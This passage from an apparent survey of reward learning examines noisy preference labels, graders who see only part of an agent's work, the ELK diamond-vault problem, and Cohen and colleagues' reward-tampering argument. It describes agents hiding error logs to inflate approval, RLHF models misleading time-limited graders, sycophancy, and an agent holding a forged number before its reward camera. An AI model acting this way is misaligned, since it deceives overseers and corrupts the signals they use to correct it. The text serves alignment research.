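(−β) × ((−r_A) − (−r_B)) = β × (r_A − r_B)

An annotator who chooses A 88% of the time could equally well prefer A and usually say so, or prefer B and usually pick the wrong option. Dawid and Skene's model has the same kind of ambiguity.

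*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the problem is much more general. The paper splits a person into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The task is to infer both from behaviour. The first theorem states that every reward function fits every pattern of behaviour, given a suitable planner. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward.

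Suppose someone always picks the longer of two answers. They may want long answers and choose well, want short answers and choose wrongly every time, or have no preference and pick the longer answer by reflex. Watching them for longer doesn't show which is true, because the theorem holds even when the person's behaviour is completely known. Whatever a machine does on the person's behalf, some reward function fits the behaviour and makes the machine's choice at least half as bad as the worst possible outcome.

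Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple hypotheses doesn't help here, although it usually gets around results like this, as in the description-length calculation for the strawberry labels. Any planner and reward that reproduce the behaviour together describe it, so they can't be much shorter than its shortest description. But "this person acts by reflex and wants nothing" needs only that description and a few extra lines, as does "this person wants to do exactly what they do". These accounts are about as simple as an account can be, yet they are useless for learning what someone wants. The mirror image of any account, which negates the reward and has the planner minimise it, is only two minus signs longer than the original.

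"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" conjectures that the sensible account of a person, with realistic wants and realistic biases, is longer than the useless ones. It gives arguments for this but no proof. A full account would have to put numbers on hundreds of biases. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account would also have to settle what counts as a mistake, but people from different cultures disagree about that, and one person may change their mind after hearing an argument. The proofs also assume a reasonable programming language for measuring length, since an artificial one could make the sensible account arbitrarily short. Even if the conjecture is false and the sensible account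 is very short, its mirror image is almost equally short.

### Assumptions that could settle the matter

People often agree when they judge what others want and what mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone, and propose giving machines a minimal set of them. A positive β is one such assumption, and a strong one, because it treats every error as random. If annotators reliably prefer a confident tone, the formula can only represent that bias as part of the reward. Other researchers have built particular biases, such as short-sightedness, into the planner and inferred them together with the person's preferences. This works only to the extent that the list of biases is right, and a wrong model of a person can produce bad decisions with high confidence.

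Having several annotators can also help. If one picks A over B 88% of the time and another does so 62% of the time, the formula gives the first a reliability β about four times as high, whatever the gap between the answers' rewards. An annotator who usually chooses the opposite of everyone else gets a negative β. But flipping the sign of every β and every reward fits the data equally well, and a bias that all the annotators share still looks like part of the reward.

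Asking the same person again provides a different kind of evidence. The position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeating questions at a later date, rewording them and changing the order of the options. This approach assumes that a real preference survives a change of wording. The tests can expose unstable answers, but an annotator with a consistent misunderstanding will pass them all, for example by always taking "helpful" to mean "informative" when the designers meant something broader.

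### What preference labels contain

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated the percentage of preference labels that are wrong in five public data sets. Their estimates were 1.44% for PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.58% for HelpSteer, 6.09% for UltraFeedback, 38.97% for HH-RLHF and 47.77% for SHP. People labelled HH-RLHF and SHP, and a language model labelled UltraFeedback.

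Pan and colleagues got these figures by running Cleanlab, software for confident learning, and dividing the number of flagged examples by the total. Many of the flagged labels may well be correct, as many were in the popular test sets. The two highest figures are especially doubtful. If 48% of yes-or-no labels were wrong at random, the data would be nearly useless. Pan and colleagues also scored answers one at a time, whereas HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two answers someone preferred. A decent answer that lost to a better one may therefore look mislabelled even though the annotator chose correctly.

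Their own remedy trains the reward model on only a fraction of the examples, leaving out those whose labels clash with the labels of similar texts. It beat other noise-handling methods on their benchmarks. It should work best on isolated mistakes, because the labels don't clash when annotators make the same mistake about all similar texts.

Errors may also depend on the annotator's condition at the time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress or distress during the work could change what annotators reward, for example by making them favour immediate emotional validation. In their version of the formula, each answer has a different reward in each state s, and the reward model learns from the average over states:

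P(A preferred to B) = average over s of sigmoid(r_A(s) − r_B(s))

Suppose rested annotators choose a frank answer over a soothing one 70% of the time, and strained annotators only 40% of the time. If four-fifths of the labels come from strained annotators, the overall rate is 46%, and the reward model learns to prefer the soothing answer. Collecting more labels under the same conditions makes the estimate more precise but leaves it near 46%. If strain occurred at random and pushed judgements in no particular direction, its effect would average out like other noise.

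Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and they report no measurements. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate harmful content. It is unknown whether this evidence applies to people who compare chatbot answers, though some workers may do both jobs.

Ghafouri and colleagues raise the more basic concern that some labels express no preference at all. Annotators have to submit a label whether or not they have a preference. The paper draws on a 1964 study of public opinion by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same question months apart. Later research found that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

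They tested this on PRISM and on PluriHarms, a set of ratings of how harmful prompts are. Both use 100-point scales. They compared ratings that the same person gave to two very similar items, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harmfulness of two differently worded requests for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems as 100 and 0.

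Ghafouri and colleagues then classified the 44 PRISM cases in which the content was identical. They attributed 25 to having no preference, 14 to preferences made up on the spot, 4 to faults in the task or careless reading, and 1 to a real but unsettled view. They had picked these cases because the ratings disagreed, so the proportions can't be generalized to all ratings. Raters in PRISM and PluriHarms also give scores, which may be harder than comparing two concrete answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many judgements of clear differences in quality probably reflect stable preferences.

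In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators also gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, and removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the difference in ratings could be a ceiling effect, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Nobody has yet shown that removing the inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

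One objection is that a richer Bradley-Terry model, with separate parameters for each annotator and item, could account for all of these cases. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist but argue that the cases need different treatment. A designer should drop a label that expresses no preference, but should ask a better question when the preference depends on the wording.

### Wrong answers in automatically checked training

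Labels may be wrong even when a program checks the answers. In mathematics, for example, a program can compare a model's final answer with a stored solution and give a reward of 1 or 0, but the stored solution is itself a label that someone or something produced. The program here is the grader, the term for whatever person, program or model scores a learner's outputs. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and much of the recent progress in machine reasoning came from it.

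Several studies in 2025 suggested that this hardly matters. In one, a model trained entirely on wrong solutions scored within 5% of a model trained on correct ones on a standard mathematics test. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of those "wrong" solutions and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had not recognised a correct answer in a different format. They used GPT-5 Pro and manual checks to remove 16.4% of the data, then trained the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the rest.

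The model now scored 8.5 to 10% lower than with correct solutions, depending on the test. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format. The drop grew steadily with the share of wrong solutions, starting from 1.5% when one in ten was wrong. Solutions chosen at random did even more harm, leaving the model worse than before training.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced the wrong solutions itself, so they were mistakes it was already inclined to make. During training, it earned 149% more reward on them than on correct solutions, and its answers became less varied. It could match the labels without learning anything about where they came from.

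Zhu and Kang tried five improved algorithms on data in which half of the solutions were wrong, and all five ended 3.1 to 7.3% below ordinary training on correct data. One was a reinforcement-learning method similar to the loss corrections that use a noise transition matrix. It brought no consistent gain even with the true error rates supplied, because it assumes that errors are random, and these errors depended on the question.

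Human mistakes had a similar effect. BIRD is a data set for translating questions into database queries. Zhu and Kang found errors in 372 of 600 sampled examples. Training on the original sample instead of the corrected one lowered accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1% across five larger models. Their results cover only tasks with definite answers and one training method, so they do not show how much noise RLHF can tolerate on open-ended questions.

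### Graders who see only part of the situation

The Bradley-Terry formula also assumes that people know what they are comparing. An assistant that browses the web or runs software does much of its work out of sight, and Lang and colleagues worked out in 2024 what happens when graders judge only the visible part. In their model, the grader sees a record o, forms beliefs about what really happened, and compares the expected total reward G under those beliefs:

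P(o preferred to o′) = sigmoid(β × (E[G | o] − E[G | o′]))

Standard RLHF treats human comparisons as if they were about the events themselves. The reward model therefore learns how good the events look to the grader, and RLHF trains the agent to maximise that.

In the main example, an agent installs graphics software, and the grader sees only a log. The agent can add a short command that discards error messages. If an installation fails and the errors are hidden, the log is empty, and the grader can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. Suppose a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden failure −6, and not trying 0. A grader who thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure values the empty log at −0.6, far above the −5 for a visible failure. A successful installation looks the same either way, so hiding errors is the better strategy. With these numbers, hiding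 errors remains better until the grader is more than 83% sure that an empty log means a hidden failure.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent looks better than the best honest behaviour would, and the grader overestimates it by more. The opposite problem is overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value so that the grader won't underestimate it. In a second example, a successful installation normally produces no message, but the agent can turn on a long log that the user would prefer not to see. If the grader suspects that no message means the agent skipped the installation, RLHF favours the log.

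They prove that the learned behaviour must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when three conditions hold: the same events always produce the same record, RLHF settles on behaviour that is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal behaviour does not look optimal to the grader. The agent can learn to hide errors without a model of the grader, because hiding them earned more reward than showing them. Hiding errors is also closer to tampering than the plastic strawberry was, because it removes evidence that the grader would have used.

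A grader who knew exactly how the agent behaves would not be fooled, because they could work out what a silent log usually means. Realistic graders can't, so Lang and colleagues tried building the grader's beliefs into the reward model. In four small tests with simulated graders, standard RLHF never found the best behaviour, while the adjusted version found it three times, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth test, the grader could not see whether a successful installation had used the hiding command, so their choices reflected only an average value for installations with and without it. Even unlimited comparisons and an exact model of the grader would not be enough to determine the two values separately.

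The adjustment also requires knowing what graders believe, which in a complex setting the graders may not know themselves. But where the comparisons do determine the reward, small mistakes about the grader's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the reward. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the idea further and describes a simple special case in which the reward model receives only what the grader saw, so it can't attribute the grader's approval to hidden events. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) deals with the reverse situation, in which the learner can't observe everything that matters, such as a user's goals. It bases rewards on estimates of the hidden state instead of on the visible text or clicks alone.

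### Models that became more convincing

A grader may also have all the evidence but too little time to use it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF would then make models more persuasive without making them more accurate. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

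For the questions, they trained against two reward models, one learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and the other from people's general preferences between chatbot responses. For programming, they had noticed that people checked programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. These graders had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

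| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Graders' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. On the questions, the trained models invented more plausible quotations and statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the graders wrote. The graders spent slightly longer on these programs and still made more mistakes. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less.

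*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious problems in the code behind what had looked like good evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. The training program cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained, and the reward models never saw the passages. The model could not work out the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, so a persuasive argument was the main thing left to reward.

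Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full passages and using a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing information therefore explains why the model failed to learn, but the change of model or prompting seems to have mattered too.

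They did not repeat the study with human graders, and tested only one of the three settings. The programming task had a milder version of the same fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short. Wen and colleagues' measurements still show that models trained in this way can fool people, but they are weak evidence about what happens when the model and its reward model are both given the relevant facts. The faulty set-up is close to the situation Lang and colleagues analysed, where the reward model is given the argument but not the evidence.

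Other evidence since 2024 is consistent with Wen and colleagues' original claim. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction score to over 80%, and increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that are true but misleading. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses models' tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's summary, annotators' bias towards agreement can enter the reward model, and training then strengthens that bias if the agreeable answers the language model already gives score higher on average than its other answers.

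A textbook also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how OpenAI's GPT-4o became so flattering after an update in April 2025 that it endorsed one user's claim to be God. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback can reward misleading people and that this has happened in deployed systems. But they attribute those cases to feedback from users, who rate answers to their own questions and may enjoy being agreed with. They consider it much less clear how often paid annotators' judgements have the same effect.

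## The diamond in the vault and the reporter that predicts its labeller

In the software installation example from Lang and colleagues, the grader couldn't tell from an empty log whether the agent had hidden a failure. The agent's computation might contain the answer, so it seems natural to ask the agent. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) considered how to train a model to report such facts truthfully when people can't check its answers. They wrote it for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group.

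The SmartVault is an imaginary building that guards a diamond with sensors and machinery. People can't operate the machinery, so an AI does it. The AI's predictor takes recent camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. A search procedure then looks for actions whose predicted footage people would approve of.

Some actions produce good footage but leave the diamond missing. The AI might swap the diamond for a fake or make the camera play a recording. Extra cameras would help, but a more capable search may find ways around those too. To predict correctly what a hacked camera will show, though, the predictor must represent the hack in some form. ARC calls the problem of getting at this information "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK.

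### Two reporters with the same loss

The obvious approach is to add a second network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People study the footage and the actions, then supply the training answers. They label only cases they are sure about, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is easy to spot. The hope is that the reporter will also answer correctly in cases that would fool the labellers.

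To see what it might learn instead, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which and probabilities describing those dependencies. The predictor's variables may differ greatly from a person's. It might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person has a single variable for whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country.

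Two reporters fit the training answers:

- **The direct translator** converts the predictor's variables into the person's. It searches the points in space for the diamond and reports which of the person's categories that location falls under.
- **The human simulator** takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor. It then works out what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
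|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robbers fail | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robbers take the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| The robbers take it behind a picture whose edge is visible | The diamond, with an odd border | No | No | No |
| The robbers take it and play a perfect recording | The diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

The two reporters give the same answers in the first three cases, so their training loss is the same under any loss function. They differ only in the last case, which the training set leaves out because people would label it wrongly. Examples of clumsy tampering don't separate the reporters either, because a person notices the tampering too.

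If the training set includes a case like the last one, its label favours the simulator, just as predictable errors favoured the button in the strawberry example. One such error per 1,000 labels could give the simulator an advantage of up to about 1,100 bits over 100,000 labels. Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling errors aside because the ambiguity exists even without them.

### Proposed remedies and their counterexamples

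ARC treats the search for a remedy as a game. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a situation in which that strategy would produce a bad reporter. The situation has to be possible but need not be likely, so a proposal that loses the game might still work on real systems. Christiano and colleagues chose this strict standard because they worry that methods that work on today's AI could fail soon after AI overtakes people, with little time left to replace them.

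In one proposal, the labels come from a trusted person who operates the vault, tries to fool the camera, and then answers the questions. The operator knows which of a hundred software flaws they exploited, while an observer might think to check only three, so a reporter that simulates the observer gets some answers wrong. But a reporter that simulates an observer with much more time could check all hundred and match every label. It would still miss an attack that no person understands, such as one that uses an obscure property of transistors to corrupt the camera's memory.

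Other proposals penalise some feature of the reporter, such as its complexity. A complexity penalty should favour the translator, because translating requires only definitions of human concepts in the predictor's terms, whereas simulating a person requires that person's whole picture of the world and a way of reasoning with it. The counterexample is a predictor whose concepts are so remote from ours that the definitions become longer than the model of the person. Counting the people in a room is fairly easy if the predictor represents solid bodies. The definition is longer if the predictor represents molecules, and longer still if it represents atoms or fields, while the model of the person stays the same length.

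A penalty on computing time is meant to favour the translator, which can reuse what the predictor has already computed, while the simulator has to reason through the footage for every question. But finding the relevant facts in a predictor with 10¹³ variables could be slow, and the reasoning behind the training questions may be easy, so the simulator could still be faster. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less discouraging than the earlier ones, because well-chosen hard questions might still give the translator a lasting advantage.

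They also considered penalising the reporter for answering late. The predictor infers that a theft will happen before it computes the final footage, so a translator could answer early. Their counterexample is a careful robber who first hacks the camera to show the diamond for ever, and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. At the moment of the hack, it is already certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet clear whether the robber will take it. A reporter that answers "yes" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so therefore finishes sooner than the translator, and gives the wrong answer.

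ARC then offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. ARC's *ELK prize results* groups most of them by the counterexample that defeats them. One group starts from two cases with identical footage. The diamond is safe in one case, but in the other it has been stolen and the camera hacked. The simulator must give the same answer in both cases, but the translator can tell them apart. Training could therefore reward a reporter whose answers change with the predictor's internal state.

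The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed, an arbitrary number that fixes the result of a simulated dice roll. The reporter works out which situations a person would consider possible, given the footage, and uses the seed to pick one with the probabilities that the person would assign. If a person would be 90% sure that the diamond is safe, the reporter answers "yes" for about nine states in ten and "no" for the rest. Its answers vary, but it doesn't answer "no" more often when the diamond is actually missing. In training, people are sure of the answers, so the random choice nearly always matches the label.

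A stronger version requires the answers to be useful to another AI, for example in reconstructing the predictor's state. A reporter can get around this requirement by using its answers as a code. When the footage leaves a person unsure, as it does whenever tampering is plausible, the reporter can give whichever answer carries the most information to the other AI, whether or not it is true. The Alignment Research Center gave prizes to proposals that only this counterexample defeated, because it isn't clear that a reporter could compute such a code efficiently.

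The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later tried to find facts inside a model by searching for the reason behind correlations in its output. *Finding gliders in the game of life*, from ARC, illustrates this with a simple simulated world, where the aim is to locate small moving patterns called gliders. All the proposals above treat a person's answer as a label for the truth. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio instead proposes marking such statements as claims that someone made.

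### Which reporter would training favour?

The counterexamples show only that training could produce a simulator. To compare the simulator with the translator by description length, let T be the length of the translator in bits, S the length of the simulator, and E the extra bits the translator needs to account for labelling errors that the simulator predicts. A learner that minimises total description length learns the translator only if T + E is less than S. Like the earlier calculation in bits, this inequality describes an ideal learner.

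The natural abstraction hypothesis, that the structure of the world leads many different learners to similar concepts, is mainly a claim about T. If it is true, a capable predictor probably has something close to our concept of a diamond, and the translator can be short. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, AI safety researcher John Wentworth (2024) gave this hypothesis as his best guess at the main difference between his views and Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky had earlier described AI as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth gives a 10 to 20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this. If so, he thinks, nobody could reliably express human instructions in the AI's own terms, and a 99% chance of catastrophe would be a reasonable estimate.

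Yudkowsky's reply under Wentworth's post was more moderate than Wentworth's summary of his view. He expected some overlap in concepts used to predict the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons. He expected less overlap in concepts about possible actions, and the least in concepts that depend on the mind using them, such as "easy to understand" or human values.

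A diamond's location should be among the easier concepts on this account. In the discussion of the post, a former colleague of Yudkowsky's recalled that he had once expected this kind of problem to be solved along the way, partly because carbon atoms in a diamond are a stable concept. Yudkowsky guessed that more of his disagreement with Wentworth concerned whether machine learning can reliably aim an AI at a chosen concept, even when the AI has that concept. Wentworth answered that he didn't expect ordinary training to do this either. They therefore disagree less about the reporter than the post's title suggests, since neither trusts training on labels to pick out the translator, even if T is small.

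Wentworth also argued, though he was playing devil's advocate, that a capable learner would move towards modelling the physical causes of its labels. He imagined an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. Its model contains people, since they are made of fields, but none of its reasoning uses human concepts. Such an AI could pass an exam without understanding the questions as a person does. It could predict how each possible answer would physically affect the grader, and give the one the grader would mark correct. Yudkowsky makes the same point with the strawberry and the button.

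Another participant explained why this might go unnoticed in training. As long as a person is there to approve or disapprove, predicting the person's physical reactions gives the right results. Once the AI works alone, it has to extrapolate what the person would have said. Its extrapolation may rest on physical quantities that happened to match the person's judgement during training but mean nothing to a human reader.

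A sceptic in the same exchange replied that predicting text already constantly trains a model to turn its internal state into human language. The sceptic also expected a preference for simple hypotheses to push a model trained on English towards the concepts of English speakers. Both sides accepted that simulating the world at the level of quantum fields is computationally impossible. One commenter countered that an AI that predicts the world much better than people do must use a different model from theirs, even if it understands people very well.

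The sceptic's argument makes a short translator plausible for language models, but also a short simulator, because a model that has learned to predict what people write already has much of what a simulator needs. Wentworth later suggested that what people find easy to understand might be a natural concept for any mind that predicts them. If T and S are both small, predictable labelling errors could determine which one the model learns. E grows with the number of labels, so the intended concept is most likely to be learned from a small set of carefully checked answers. Natural abstraction was still the main focus of Wentworth's research in the 2025 update to *The Plan*.

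### A reporter that reasons for itself

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that a "human simulator" reporter fails because it works out the answers for itself instead of consulting the predictor. On this reading, the term is misleading because it suggests that the fault lies in wanting to look good to people.

If the labels contain no mistakes, "work out the answer" is at least as simple an aim as "work out what a person would say", because both require the same reasoning. A reporter with the first aim is honest, but it has only learned to answer questions as hard as the ones people could label. It can't detect an attack that exploits unfamiliar physics, even though the predictor has already predicted the attack. A reporter that reasons like a human would fail in this way, and so would one that uses its own unfamiliar shortcuts.

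Removing errors from the labels brings E down to zero and takes away one reason to copy people's mistakes, but it doesn't make the reporter use the predictor. For that, translation has to be easier than independent reasoning, and the penalties on complexity and computing time are meant to make it so. The post does accept that biased labels make a reporter more likely to learn to predict what people think.

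It also mentions a possibility that its main account doesn't cover. A good predictor of a world with people in it may represent what those people believe, and their beliefs may be easier to extract than the facts. A reporter could then use the predictor as intended and still repeat human mistakes.

### "Quirky" models

In experiments on language models, the reporter is usually a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models that let them tell whether a probe followed the truth or the model's output. They trained eight open models on each of 12 data sets, which gave 96 models. The training answers were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice, but had a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. On addition problems, for example, the answers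 for Bob marked a sum as correct only if its first digit was one too high.

The researchers trained most of their probes on Alice's prompts alone. On those prompts, the model's output was meant to match the truth, so the training data didn't determine whether a probe should learn the truth or the output, much as the vault labels don't distinguish the two reporters. The truth and the output differed on Bob's prompts.

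Each probe's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random true example above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5. The hardest test took probes trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method scored 0.79. Probes trained to give Bob's wrong answers scored 0.53 on the same questions, and probes trained on correct answers scored 0.87 on Alice's hard questions. The best method therefore recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores. Without the jump in difficulty, it recovered 89%.

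The probes mostly behaved like translators, but this depended on which layer they read. Probes on the middle layers tended to track the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer that gave nearly the best results on the training questions.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation get confident and opposite scores. It needs almost no labels, so it should be able to learn from hard questions that nobody can answer. CCS recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on all the data. A related method fell from 54% to 36%. Both methods did worse with more data, which removes much of the reason for using a method that needs so few labels. CCS was also sensitive to wording. On one model, varying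 the style of the prompts reduced its recovery from 67% to slightly below zero.

In a separate test of anomaly detection, a detector fitted to the probes' outputs on Alice's easy questions could tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUROC of up to 0.95. The detector can warn people not to trust an answer, but it doesn't identify the right one.

These results show that a model can represent the truth in a readable form while giving a false answer. But the set-up made this fairly likely. The same model had learned to give correct answers for Alice, and a single name signalled when to switch. A model trained only on fallible human labels gets no such signal, and may be less likely to represent the truth separately from what people would say.

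### Elicitation with easy labels or none

A reporter trained on questions people can answer, in the hope that it will handle ones they can't, relies on easy-to-hard generalisation. Unsupervised elicitation methods such as CCS use no correct answers and look for answers that are consistent with each other. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on versions of Llama 3.1 that had not been trained as assistants. They argue that earlier tests were too easy because truth was the most noticeable pattern in the data, true and false examples were balanced, and every question had an answer. They built data sets that lacked each of these features.

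To make another feature more noticeable than truth, Canavan and colleagues took school mathematics problems, each with one right and one wrong solution, and added a sentence giving a professor's answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding unusual punctuation to one solution usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and changing a solution's tense usually lowered it by less than 2. They suspect that the professor's opinion had a larger effect because it stands out more to the model. The result is directly relevant to the human simulator because it shows that methods meant to find truth can be drawn towards what somebody believes.

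In another test, each political statement had one label for factual accuracy and an unrelated one for political leaning. When the prompt asked about leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels, as they should. When the prompt asked about accuracy, every method except one that combined many probes still matched the leaning labels better.

The second challenge was to find rare bad examples. The researchers used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75 AUROC. This imbalance couldn't affect an easy-to-hard probe, which was trained only on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. The probe scored 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter model.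 Imbalance wasn't always harmful. On the mathematics problems, two unsupervised probes did significantly worse when every training solution was right, but as well or better when every solution was wrong, which surprised the researchers.

The third challenge mixed mathematics problems with political value judgements, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give confident scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the political claims. The test measured how much of the total variation in scores came from the mathematics. This figure is 50% if a method scores both kinds of claim alike, and close to 100% if it gives confident scores only to the mathematics. Every method scored below 60%, including some that were good at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

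Canavan and colleagues then tried two improvements. They trained a probe on labelled easy examples and unlabelled hard ones together, and separately combined up to 256 probes in the hope that some would track the truth. Both improvements helped in some cases, but neither worked reliably across the three challenges.

They did not test methods that retrain the whole model, as Burns and colleagues did in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, or models that deliberately resist elicitation. Some of the data was also artificial, and some methods simply separated mathematics from politics because the two subjects are so different. The researchers had correct answers to compare with in all of these tests, but people would mainly want such methods for questions whose answers they don't know. Canavan and colleagues warn that a failure on such questions could stay hidden until it does serious damage.

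## The agent that asks what its reward measures

A reporter trained on people's answers can only fit the labels it receives, but an agent that acts in the world can also experiment on whatever produces its feedback, as the strawberry AI could with its plastic fruit. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue from this difference that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably take control of its own reward.

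Cohen explains the argument in a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. To set aside the difficulty of measuring what people want, he imagines a magic box that always displays how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the picture, and a wire carries the number to the agent as its reward. The agent has to learn which actions make the number go up.

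Cohen has seen no convincing way to turn the instruction "make the world better" into a program that chooses actions as intended. The agent has to learn how well it is doing through some physical process, even if that process is only a person typing in how satisfied they are.

### Two hypotheses about reward

The agent can explain its past rewards in at least two ways. The world hypothesis, which Cohen calls the distal model, is that reward equals the number on the box. The signal hypothesis, which he calls the proximal model, is that reward equals the number the camera records. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have always matched, so both hypotheses fit every past reward perfectly and more experience of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

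The agent can use a piece of paper to distinguish the world hypothesis from the signal hypothesis. Suppose the box shows 0.6, and the agent holds a paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The world hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6, and the signal hypothesis predicts 1. The program reads whatever number is in front of the camera, so the reward is 1, and the world hypothesis is wrong about where reward comes from.

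As with the strawberry AI's experiments, no test could give the opposite result, because the box can affect the reward only through the picture. Cohen and colleagues write that the agent can "never disambiguate the message from the referent". It may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied people, and no observation can refute this.

The trainers could stage the paper test themselves and press a button that means "this reward doesn't count". The agent could then adopt a slightly longer signal hypothesis, in which reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. The world hypothesis stays the same length, so with enough such exceptions, an agent that prefers simple hypotheses might ignore the signal hypothesis. Cohen would like to see research on whether this is practical.

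### When a test pays

The agent can have good reason to run the test even if it thinks the signal hypothesis is unlikely. Suppose it gives that hypothesis 10% credence and the world hypothesis 90%. Honest work earns 0.6 per step on either hypothesis. Holding up the paper earns 1 per step if the signal hypothesis is right. If the world hypothesis is right, it earns 0.5, because the world gets a little worse while the agent neglects its work.

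Holding up the paper permanently, whatever happens, has an expected reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 per step. This is less than the reward from honest work, and the plan would be worthwhile only if the agent's credence were above 20%.

But the agent can also hold up the paper for one step, look at the reward, and go back to work if the reward has fallen. With N steps left, the expected total is:

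0.1 × N + 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.6 × (N − 1)) = 0.64N − 0.09

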